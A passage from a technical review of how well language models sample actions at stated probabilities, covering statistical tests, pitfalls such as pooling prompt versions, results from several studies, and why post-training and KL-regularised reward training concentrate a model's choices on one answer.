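Gu and colleagues also counted how often each digit followed each other digit. These counts can reveal patterns that a correlation misses, such as a model never repeating its last answer, but with ten digits they require enough samples to fill a table of 100 cells. A similar check applies when a model draws several quantities together. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for pairs of correlated numbers, with all pairs in one response. The second numbers passed the KS test when taken alone, but failed when the analysis included only pairs whose first number was positive.

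A test of whether a model in the absent-minded driver's position chooses independently at each junction has to track whole journeys. The model should continue at the first junction in two-thirds of journeys, and at the second in two-thirds of the journeys that reach it. If both calls share one random draw, the first frequency will be correct, but every journey that passes the first junction will also pass the second.

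### Prompt versions and the pooling error

Foster counterbalanced his prompts to separate a model's response to the stated probabilities from its preferences for certain letters or positions. He labeled the two actions with three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, and W and Z), assigned each pair both ways, and listed the actions in both orders. This made 12 versions of every question, in which each letter stood for each action and appeared in each position equally often.

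Pooling the versions can hide such preferences, as it did with Gemma 4. If a model always picks the first option in 40 replies to each of 12 versions, it can pick action A 240 times out of 480, which exactly matches a fifty-fifty target. But an opponent who knows which version the model received can predict every choice.

An analyst can catch this error by testing whether all versions share the same probability. With 12 versions, the chi-square statistic for that test averages 11 if they do. For the model that always picks the first option, it is 480. The analyst can also calculate the TV distance for each version and then average the distances. For this model, the average is 0.5, while the TV distance of the pooled frequencies is 0.

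An experiment's design can make the pooled share of an action close to 50 per cent whatever the model does. In Foster's game at *k* = 2, swapping the two actions for both players leaves the payoffs unchanged. Each prompt that lists Top first is therefore identical to one in which the same letter stands for Bottom, and the pooled share of Top must be close to 50 per cent. Foster left *k* = 2 out of his tests against equilibrium for this reason.

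Prompt versions also affect the margin of error. The 480 replies above amount to only 12 observations, because all the replies to each version are the same. If the versions are a sample of the many ways to phrase the question, the standard error of the pooled share is about 15 percentage points. It would be 2.3 points if the replies were independent draws with one common probability.

Researchers allow for this by clustering, treating the replies to one version as a group that may share the same error. The standard formulas for clustered errors are unreliable with as few as 12 groups, so Foster used a method called the wild cluster bootstrap to test whether the prize affected choices. It creates many artificial data sets in which the prize has no effect, each time multiplying all the errors in a group by one random number. The p-value is the share of these data sets with an estimated effect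 at least as strong as the one in the real data.

### Many tests, and gaps that matter

A perfect sampler fails one test in 20 on average at the 5 per cent level. If an analyst tests it on nine independent targets, it has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least one. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops rejecting at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Foster applied the correction to the four game results he tested for each model and condition.

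Zhao and colleagues instead set a stricter level of 1 per cent for every test, which gives a perfect sampler an 86 per cent chance of passing all 15. A stricter level also makes it easier for a faulty model to pass. When Kimi-K2 wrote its samples in one response, its pass rate was 13 per cent at the 5 per cent level, 20 per cent at the 1 per cent level and 33 per cent at the 0.5 per cent level. The results for independent calls did not change with the level.

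A test may correctly reject a match even when the gap is too small to matter. If the absent-minded driver continues with probability 0.68 instead of 2/3, a test with 100,000 calls will almost certainly reject a match, yet his expected payoff falls by only about 0.0005. A small test can also miss a larger gap. With 100 calls, a model that continues with probability 0.75 instead of 2/3 will pass more often than not.

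Equivalence testing can show that a model is close enough to its target. The analyst chooses an acceptable margin around the target in advance, and at the 5 per cent level the model passes if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for its probability falls inside that margin. For a target of one half and a margin of five percentage points either side, a perfect sampler needs about 860 calls to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. With 120 calls it could not pass, because even a count of 60 gives an interval from about 42.5 to 57.5 per cent.

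The margin should depend on the payoffs. An error of *δ* in the driver's probability of going on lowers his expected payoff by 3*δ*², so if he can accept a loss of 0.01, the margin can be nearly six percentage points.

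## What frequencies models produce when told the probabilities

In most experiments where the prompt states each action's probability and asks the model to choose one, the model chooses the most likely action in almost every call. Jang and colleagues made 200 independent calls to GPT-4o for each of several target distributions, at a temperature of 1. The table shows the rounded frequencies for four of these targets.

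| Stated probabilities | Observed frequencies | TV distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 |

A model that always gives the same answer has a TV distance of 1 − *q* from the target, where *q* is the stated probability of that answer. The distances therefore increase down the table even though GPT-4o behaved nearly the same way in every row. When the prompt asked for five equally likely answers, GPT-4o gave the same one in 94.3 per cent of calls, which puts the distance at about 0.74.

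The stated probabilities did affect which answer the model gave. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, the answer changed from A to B. In the third row of the table, GPT-4o never gave any of the three answers assigned a probability of zero. It also followed an instruction to always output 5. GPT-4o obeyed the parts of an instruction that a single answer can satisfy, but it did not match the stated probabilities, which requires a series of answers.

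Changing the prompt made little difference. On a similar set of targets, the average TV distance was 0.52 with the plain prompt and between 0.47 and 0.52 with five others. One of the five named the model's bias, and another included demonstrations.

GPT-4o also failed when Jang and colleagues simply asked for a uniform random choice, again with 200 calls per request.

| Request | Most frequent answer | Share of calls | Share under a uniform choice |
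|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

Answers to a request for a decimal number between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution. When GPT-4o was told not to pick its favourite number, 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 for a number from 1 to 100 with its reasoning turned off, and it answered 42 every time.

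Hopkins, Renda and Carbin reported in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023) that models favoured certain numbers. In *How Random Is Random?* (2024), a study of coin flips, Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that models tended to return the most likely outcome of a stated distribution.

### How choices change with the stated probability

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability *p* and "0" with probability 1−*p*. They varied *p* from 0 to 1 and made 100 independent calls for each value. At *p* = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 per cent of calls. It almost never answered "1" when *p* was below one half, and almost always did when *p* was above it. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest value Google's interface allowed, had essentially no effect. Seven other models showed the same pattern. Some of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro,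 reason before they answer, so not all of these results are for immediate answers.

To compare curves, Yang and Zhang took the area between each curve and the diagonal and multiplied it by four. A perfect sampler's curve would follow the diagonal and score 0, and a model that switches abruptly at one half would score 1.

With a step curve, a developer also cannot correct the frequencies by stating different probabilities. If a model outputs "go on" too often at a stated probability of 2/3, lowering that probability to 0.6 or 0.55 changes nothing. At about one half, the model switches to almost never outputting "go on".

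Given three options, models did not always favour the most likely one. Yang and Zhang set the probability of "1" at 40 per cent, varied the probability of "2" from 0 to 60 per cent, and gave the rest to "0". When "2" had a probability of 10 per cent, "0" was the most likely answer at 50 per cent, but its observed share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across five models.

Zhao and colleagues found similar failures across their 15 distributions. When models generated one number per independent call, 10 of the 11 failed every test. The other passed only one, which required it to output 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A perfect sampler would have passed about 163 of the 165 tests.

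For this 70/30 target, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the model's share of 1s and the target's, so a model that always answers 1 should score about 0.30. Seven of the 11 models scored between 0.29 and 0.32, and the other four between 0.02 and 0.27, so always choosing the more likely outcome is common but not universal. When the target was a uniform number between 0 and 1, the median distance was 0.17. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.25, and three models did worse.

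Models also miss the target probabilities when the random choice is part of a longer text. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, in independent calls, and to place the correct answer at A, B, C or D with equal probability. GPT-OSS-120B placed it at C in 54.6 per cent of questions and at A in 4.5 per cent. GPT-4o placed it most often at B, in 46.8 per cent of questions, and at D in 5.5 per cent.

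In another task, the models described a person in a coat for an image generator. The prompt gave target distributions for the person's sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour. Llama-3.3 made 96 per cent of the coats green, although the prompt asked for seven equally likely colours. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20 per cent. The heights had standard deviations of 0.9 to 5.6 centimetres instead of 10. The answer positions and some of these attributes varied more than GPT-4o's choices did when it simply picked between letters, but none of the models matched any of the targets.

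### Foster's stated-strategy task

Foster used a simpler task with two letters and no opponent, in which he controlled the letters, their order and the decoding settings. In the prompt, he asks the model to choose a named letter with probability π and "the other letter" with the remaining probability. Each decision starts a new conversation, though the history condition supplies a record of earlier choices.

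Across the nine values of π and the 12 prompt versions, each open-weight model gave 4,320 valid replies per condition. The three commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave 1,080 each.

| Condition | Models |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer, a single letter | Open-weight only |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | All six |
| Reasoning with access to a random-number tool | All six |
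| Reasoning in sequences of ten decisions, with and without a record of earlier choices | All six |

The next table shows the percentage of replies that gave the named letter when models answered immediately at a temperature of 1.

| Stated probability of the named letter | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 0 | 56 |
| 10% | 12 | 0 | 65 |
| 25% | 21 | 0 | 69 |
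| 33% | 31 | 0 | 71 |
| 50% | 66 | 75 | 81 |
| 67% | 89 | 100 | 89 |
| 75% | 89 | 100 | 89 |
| 90% | 89 | 100 | 90 |
| 99% | 97 | 100 | 89 |

Gemma's column shows the same step that Yang and Zhang found, this time in a model that had no chance to reason. Foster contrasts this step with human behaviour, since people tend to match their choice frequencies to the probabilities.

Qwen3.8 did vary its choices, and for targets between 10 and 33 per cent, its frequencies were within about four percentage points of the target. However, it chose the named letter more often when the stated probability was 1 per cent than when it was 10 per cent. It also chose the letter 89 per cent of the time for targets of 67, 75 and 90 per cent. Its accuracy at 90 per cent is therefore a coincidence, and a test of that target alone would have wrongly suggested that Qwen3.8 samples accurately.

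Nemotron's column rises with the stated probability, so the number had some effect, but its preference for the named letter mattered more.

Each unequal target appears in two forms, which makes it possible to check this preference. "J with probability 10 per cent" and "F with probability 90 per cent" describe the same distribution when J and F are the only options, so the named letter's shares in the two forms should add up to 100 per cent. They do for Gemma, but they total 101 to 119 per cent for Qwen3.8 and 145 to 159 per cent for Nemotron.

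The wording of a policy can therefore affect how often a model chooses each option more than the probabilities in the policy do. A developer who told Nemotron to choose J with probability 10 per cent would get J about 65 per cent of the time. Telling it to choose F with probability 90 per cent would produce J about 10 per cent of the time, the correct rate. These figures are averages over all the letters and orders that Foster used, so any particular prompt could give a different result.

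### Labels and positions

When the stated probabilities are equal, a model that follows the most likely option must choose on some other basis. In Foster's task, Gemma's immediate answers at 50 per cent depended on the order of the letters. Gemma chose the named letter in 75 per cent of replies overall, but in 53 per cent when the prompt listed it first and 97 per cent when the prompt listed it second. Gemma thus leaned both toward the named letter and toward the second one listed.

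The same model had the opposite position bias in matching pennies, where it chose the first-listed action in 78 per cent of its immediate answers. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's position bias on one task carries over to another.

Models preferred the middle of the list both before and after Gu and colleagues reordered the actions. They favoured "up", which was third in the original list, and "left" and "right", which were third and fourth in the reordered one. In Gu and colleagues' server-inspection test, the three Gemini models inspected one of the servers in at most 3.4 per cent of calls, instead of 25 per cent.

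The action labels can also have a large effect. In Foster's matching pennies game, Nemotron, when answering immediately, selected an action labeled Z 48 percentage points more often than the same action labeled W. Qwen3.8 selected an action labeled J 29 points less often than the same action labeled F. The letters have no meaning in the game, so a developer would have little reason to expect these differences.

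Yang and Zhang tested words with more meaning. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between the words in each of 11 pairs, giving each word a probability of 50 per cent. It chose "1" more often than "0", "sun" more often than "moon" and "human" more often than "alien". Yang and Zhang had marked one word in each pair in advance. On average, Gemini chose the marked word 75.5 per cent of the time when it came first and 62.6 per cent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "moon" more often than "sun", and Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first.

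When they then lowered the stated probability of the marked words to 49 per cent and listed them first, Gemini never chose any of them. So labels and positions affect a model with a step-shaped curve only when the top probabilities are equal or nearly equal, as they are in the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies and for the security agent's four servers. Labels and positions affect a model like Nemotron at every stated probability. When the stated probability was 1 per cent, Nemotron chose the named letter in 38 per cent of replies if the prompt listed it first and 74 per cent if it came second.

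### When the model sees its earlier choices

A model with a record of its earlier choices can compensate if it has chosen one action too often. In Foster's history condition, each model made ten decisions in a row with the same stated probabilities, and the prompt listed its choices so far. In the control condition, each model made the same ten decisions without the list. The models used reasoning in both conditions.

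At a stated probability of 50 per cent, the record brought most models close to their target.

| Model | Named letter without the record | Named letter with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |

The first five models did this by alternating. They switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 per cent of the time, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. Nemotron switched only 41 per cent of the time and chose the named letter eight or nine times in 26 of its 48 sequences.

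The totals were also too regular. A fair coin tossed ten times lands heads exactly five times in about a quarter of attempts, which would be about 12 of 48 sequences. All 48 of Gemma's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter, so the first nine choices in those sequences determined the tenth.

Alternating between letters cannot produce a 90/10 split. At unequal probabilities, the three commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the likelier letter regardless of the record. Haiku chose the less likely letter in 5 of 960 decisions, Gemini in 17 and Luna in 25, whereas sampling at the stated probabilities would have given about 166 for each model.

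Gemma and Qwen3.8 instead used the record to fill a quota. When the named letter had a probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 in 41. Independent draws would produce that result in about 12 sequences. Across all the unequal targets, however, Gemma chose the less likely letter 361 times and Qwen3.8 chose it 348 times, about half the expected 666.

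Gu and colleagues gave models a record of their earlier draws from the digits 0 to 9. With the whole record in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro's frequencies were reasonably close to uniform. The autocorrelations were small but negative up to a lag of about ten, as one would expect if the model avoids digits it has recently used. Counts of which digit followed which also showed that the model tended to move away from the last value.

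When the prompt contained only the most recent draw, the results were much worse. The autocorrelation was strong and changed sign at each lag, because the model tended to alternate between low digits (1 and 2) and 7. A model that sees only one earlier value can react to it but cannot use it to correct its overall frequencies. For a normal distribution, the models' frequencies remained inaccurate even with the full record.

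### Many draws in one response

A model can also produce a series of draws in a single response, where its earlier output serves as a record of the draws so far. Zhao and colleagues compared this with independent calls by asking each model for 1,000 numbers at once. The 11 models passed 18 of 165 tests this way, compared with one when they used independent calls. With all the numbers in one response, the best model passed 6 of its 15 tests and the median model passed one.

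Zhao and colleagues varied the batch size from 50 to 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Accuracy improved at first, but beyond 1,000 numbers the Wasserstein distance from the target rose steadily, whereas with random samples it would tend to shrink. Gu and colleagues also found that models often failed to produce the 1,024 values they were asked for.

In Yang and Zhang's experiments with short batches, Gemini 2.5 Pro's second answer compensated for its first. When they asked for two answers, the first followed almost the same step as before, with a score of 0.958. At a stated probability of 0.49, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". Just above 0.5, the order reversed. The average share of 1s was therefore close to one half on both sides of 0.5, as it should be, although the answers were almost completely predictable.

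This averaging explains much of the improvement as batches grow. Suppose a model always writes the whole number of 1s closest to the target. With *D* answers, its average share of 1s can only be a multiple of 1/*D*, so its response curve is a staircase that approaches the diagonal as *D* grows. That curve scores exactly 1/*D* on Yang and Zhang's measure. The next table compares this score with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

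| Answers per response | Score of exact quota filling | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.501 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.138 |

If a response contains ten answers and each has a stated probability of 0.15 of being "1", independent draws would give exactly one "1" in about 35 per cent of responses and three or more in about 18 per cent. Yang and Zhang collected 1,000 such responses. For most of the models they tested, the number of 1s clustered heavily around exactly one. Qwen 3 wrote no 1s in 98.8 per cent of its responses.

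A model's batch can even fit its target better than a random sample. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of outcomes with their observed frequencies and asked for new samples from the same distribution. The number of samples was seven times the number of possible outcomes, which ranged from 12 to 54. On average, batches from Llama3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini were closer to the table in TV distance than samples of the same size from Python's random-number generator.

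Pournemat and colleagues describe this as a surprising strength, but it is also evidence that the draws are not independent. With 12 equally likely outcomes and 84 draws, a perfect sampler has an expected TV distance of about 0.14. A method can consistently do better only if later draws depend on earlier ones in a way that suppresses chance variation. These batches would have negative excess TV. Pournemat and colleagues also tested the order of the samples and found correlations in every model's output. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the common outcomes and rarely produced the rare ones.

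### Why batches do not help an agent without memory

For some purposes, a regular batch is better than a random one. If someone wants the correct answers to 100 exam questions spread evenly over four positions, exactly 25 in each works well. But an agent that makes one decision per call needs a single draw with the right probabilities, and even when a batch has good overall frequencies, any particular item in it may not have been drawn with those probabilities.

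An agent gains almost nothing by asking for a batch and using the first item. In Yang and Zhang's experiment, the first of two answers followed nearly the same step as a single answer. Gu and colleagues compared the first and second values of many batches and found that neither followed the target across batches. For normal distributions, the first value of every batch fell within a very small range. In Foster's history condition, Gemma and Qwen3.8 filled their quotas later in a sequence but almost never chose the less likely letter in the first decision, so an agent without memory would have the same problem every time, because it makes each decision as if it were the first.

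Using the last item is not a reliable fix either. When Yang and Zhang asked Gemini for ten answers, the ninth and tenth still followed a more step-like curve than the average of all ten.

The agent's software could instead pick one item at random from each batch. If it uses only one item from each new batch, the probability of picking a "1" is the average share of 1s. Regular totals would therefore do no harm, though Yang and Zhang suspect that they would make this method work poorly. The main remaining error is in the average itself. If a model writes one "1" in every ten answers when the target is 0.15, the probability would be 0.10. A larger drawback is that the software needs its own source of random numbers to pick the item, and it could use that source to choose the action directly.

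A developer could also generate one long batch in advance and use the next item for each decision, but the software would have to remember its place in the batch. In the checkpoint version of the absent-minded driver's problem, software with such a memory could give the model its checkpoint number, and the model would not need to randomize. A record of the model's earlier choices would also remove the need, because the record would be empty only at the first checkpoint.

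## How post-training concentrates a model's choices

Nearly all the models that stick so closely to one answer have been post-trained. In post-training, developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, and turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions, preferences or rewards. When researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version, the base model's answers usually match a stated distribution more closely.

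### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use the word "calibration" for two properties. The first, factual calibration, is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model with good factual calibration is right on about 70 per cent of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.7. The second, which is part of sampling fidelity, is how closely a model's output frequencies match a requested distribution.

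A model can have accurate factual calibration without sampling actions at the probabilities it is given, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model that gives the correct answer to every exam question with probability 1 has perfect factual calibration, but it may still choose A in every call when instructed to choose A 70 per cent of the time.

Next-token prediction rewards factual calibration. The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If answer *x* follows a passage with frequency *q*(*x*), and the model gives it probability *p*(*x*), the average loss is

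−Σ *q*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Take a set of two-option questions where a model gives its answers a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering its confidence to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that base training should find improvements this easy. Their argument applies to questions that resemble the training text, and only if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it starts to write.

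The same loss does not guarantee sampling fidelity, because *q* comes from the training text, not the instruction. After a passage ending "choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3", *q*(A) is the share of such passages that continue with A. If nearly all of them do, a model minimises its loss by nearly always choosing A. Gu and colleagues suspect that models favour 7 and 42 because those numbers are common in training text. If so, a perfect text predictor would favour them too.

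### Factual calibration before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early and well-known comparison of GPT-4's probabilities before and after post-training. OpenAI took part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, grouped the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them, and plotted the share of correct options in each group. The base model's probabilities generally matched those shares, but the match was much worse after post-training. On other multiple-choice exams, the two versions were about equally accurate on average, so post-training seems to have changed GPT-4's probabilities more than its knowledge.

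Later studies found the same pattern in other models. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, whatever their size, while many post-trained models were overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 21 per cent for GPT-4o.

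*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured the same error on five multiple-choice datasets. Most of the tasks involved predicting a person's answers from their earlier ones. The table gives the average over the five datasets.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 |

Post-training made Gemma and Qwen worse on all five datasets but made Llama better on four. In a different test, however, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on MMLU and that several post-trained versions were overconfident.

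### Sampling from a stated distribution

Gu and colleagues asked base and post-trained models for a random digit from 0 to 9. They turned off the post-trained models' reasoning and read the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo3-7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7 and 13.6 per cent. OLMo3-7B-Think, the post-trained version, gave 69.4 per cent to the digit 3 and 15.5 per cent to 7. From these figures, the TV distance from equal probabilities is 0.11 for the base model and 0.65 for the post-trained one. For Qwen3-8B, it is 0.12 before post-training and 0.77 after.

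Jang and colleagues tested three pairs of open-weight models on five targets, with 200 calls per target at a temperature of 1. The table shows the TV distances for three of the targets and the average over all five, which would be about 0.04 by chance for a perfect sampler. The other two targets were a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5.

| Target | Llama 3.1 8B, base / post-trained | Mistral 7B v0.3, base / post-trained | Qwen2.5 7B, base / post-trained |
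|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.30 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| Average of all five | 0.19 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.54 |

The average distance rose in every family, and a second run with a different random seed gave the same result. On all five targets, the post-trained Qwen's distance equals that of a model that always gives the same most likely answer. The post-trained Mistral's distance of 0.73 on the second target is higher than that strategy could produce. To reach 0.73, Mistral must have given one of the three middle answers in at least 73 per cent of calls, although their stated probabilities add up to only 20 per cent. Post-training can therefore concentrate choices on an answer that the instruction makes unlikely.

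Llama is again a partial exception. After post-training, it matched the 70/30 target almost perfectly, but its distance on the fair coin rose from 0.05 to 0.41. Sorensen and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models on seven datasets with known target distributions, most based on people's answers. Measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is also 0 for identical distributions, the post-trained model was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on a task about random draws from an urn, where its divergence fell from 0.124 to 0.086.

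To find out when the damage occurs, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The distances are averages over the same five targets.

| Version | What the latest stage trains on | TV distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary text | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 0.411 |
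| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

The distance rose at every stage, mostly in the first two. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, so the figures do not show what effect any stage would have alone.

Extra training alone does not seem to cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base model as the post-trained Qwen, and its developers trained it on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and much better than the post-trained model's 0.540.

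The base and post-trained models received different prompts, which is a possible objection to the comparison. Jang and colleagues first showed the base models three example questions with answers, because base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. The post-trained models received only the instruction, in their usual chat format.

Another experiment used the example-based prompt throughout and varied only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added the result to the base weights. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the effect of tuning. For OLMo-2, the tuned model was the version after supervised fine-tuning.

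| α | OLMo-2, TV distance | Qwen2.5, TV distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

As α increased from 0 to 1.25, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen and from 0.40 to 0.55 for OLMo-2. The prompt format made some difference, since the fully tuned Qwen scored 0.459 here and 0.540 in chat format. But about three-quarters of the original gap between the base and post-trained Qwen remains when both receive the same prompt.

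### Why rewards favour a single answer

In reinforcement learning, a program or another model gives each complete response a numerical reward, and training adjusts the language model's weights to increase the average reward. When the rewards come from human feedback, the scoring model has learned to predict which of two texts a person would prefer.

As in a one-off decision with no opponent, always choosing the better of two actions earns a higher average reward than mixing them, unless their rewards are equal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the rewards represented human preferences perfectly.

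Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, often the version from before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities *P* have moved from the reference probabilities *P*₀:

KL(*P*, *P*₀) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*P*₀(*x*)).

Training then tries to maximize

Σ *P*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β KL(*P*, *P*₀),

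where *r*(*x*) is the reward for response *x* and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a term λ(Σ *P*(*x*) − 1), which makes the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

*r*(*x*) − β[ln(*P*(*x*)/*P*₀(*x*)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for ln *P*(*x*) gives ln *P*₀(*x*) + *r*(*x*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. The best probabilities are therefore

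*P*\*(*x*) = *P*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes them sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.1. The reference model's ratio of A to B is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The formula multiplies this ratio by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026, which gives about 51,395. The post-trained model therefore chooses A with probability 0.99998 and B about once in 51,000 calls. With β = 1, A's probability would rise only to 0.86. If B had the higher reward instead, with β still at 0.1, B's probability would be about 0.9999, even though the reference model chooses A more often.

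The reward difference divided by β adds to the logit gap between the two actions. In this example, it adds 10 nats to a gap of 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats for GPT-4o on a 70/30 target. A correct reference model and a reward difference of about 1.4 at β = 0.1 would produce that gap. OpenAI has not published the values it used, so this shows only that a fairly small reward difference would be enough.

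If A and B have equal rewards, the factor exp(*r*/β) is the same for both and the 70/30 split does not change. A scorer should reward both answers equally when the request is for a 70/30 mixture, because either is acceptable on any one occasion. But a scorer who judges one answer at a time cannot tell whether the frequencies are right, and may prefer A because the instruction makes it more likely. Even a slight preference matters when β is small. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 in A's favor would raise its probability from 0.70 to 0.86.

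When rewards are equal, any errors in the reference model also remain. If supervised tuning turned a 70/30 target into 98/2, the formula leaves it at 98/2. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equal rewards and weak penalties, both common in practice, tend to concentrate the optimum itself.

A weak penalty can also make training drift away from an optimum that spreads probability over many answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for every valid answer and 0 for anything else. In theory, a model trained this way with a very small penalty weight β should keep the base model's proportions among the valid answers. But if the model cannot reproduce those proportions exactly while avoiding invalid answers, a narrower set of answers may score better. At β = 0.01, for example,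 replacing an even split between two answers with just one of them adds 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, to the penalty. An increase of 0.7 percentage points in the share of valid answers is enough to offset this.

Without a KL penalty, even answers that start out equally likely may not stay that way. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that two common training methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually settle on a single action if there is no KL penalty and each update is small enough. Both methods learn from sampled answers, so an answer that happens to come up often can gain probability and then come up even more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it.

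### Concentration without rewards

Reward training cannot fully explain the increase in TV distance. Mistral's developers describe the post-training of Mistral 7B v0.3 as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet the model's average TV distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45. OLMo-2's distance also rose during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards.

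Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as base training, but *q* now describes the example answers. If these nearly always give one correct answer to each question, a model minimizes the loss by putting almost all its probability on that answer, and it may do the same when asked for a random choice. Post-trained models also have trouble adapting to examples in a prompt, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest a similar cause, too much training on tasks with a single right answer. Supervised training on random draws, by contrast, can teach a model to spread its answers.

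Supervised fine-tuning may harm factual calibration less than it harms sampling fidelity. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B v0.1: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Only the last was badly calibrated on factual questions. Jang and colleagues tested a Mistral model post-trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its TV distance was at least 0.30 on every target. The two studies used different releases of Mistral with different tuning, so this contrast is only suggestive.

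### What base models get wrong

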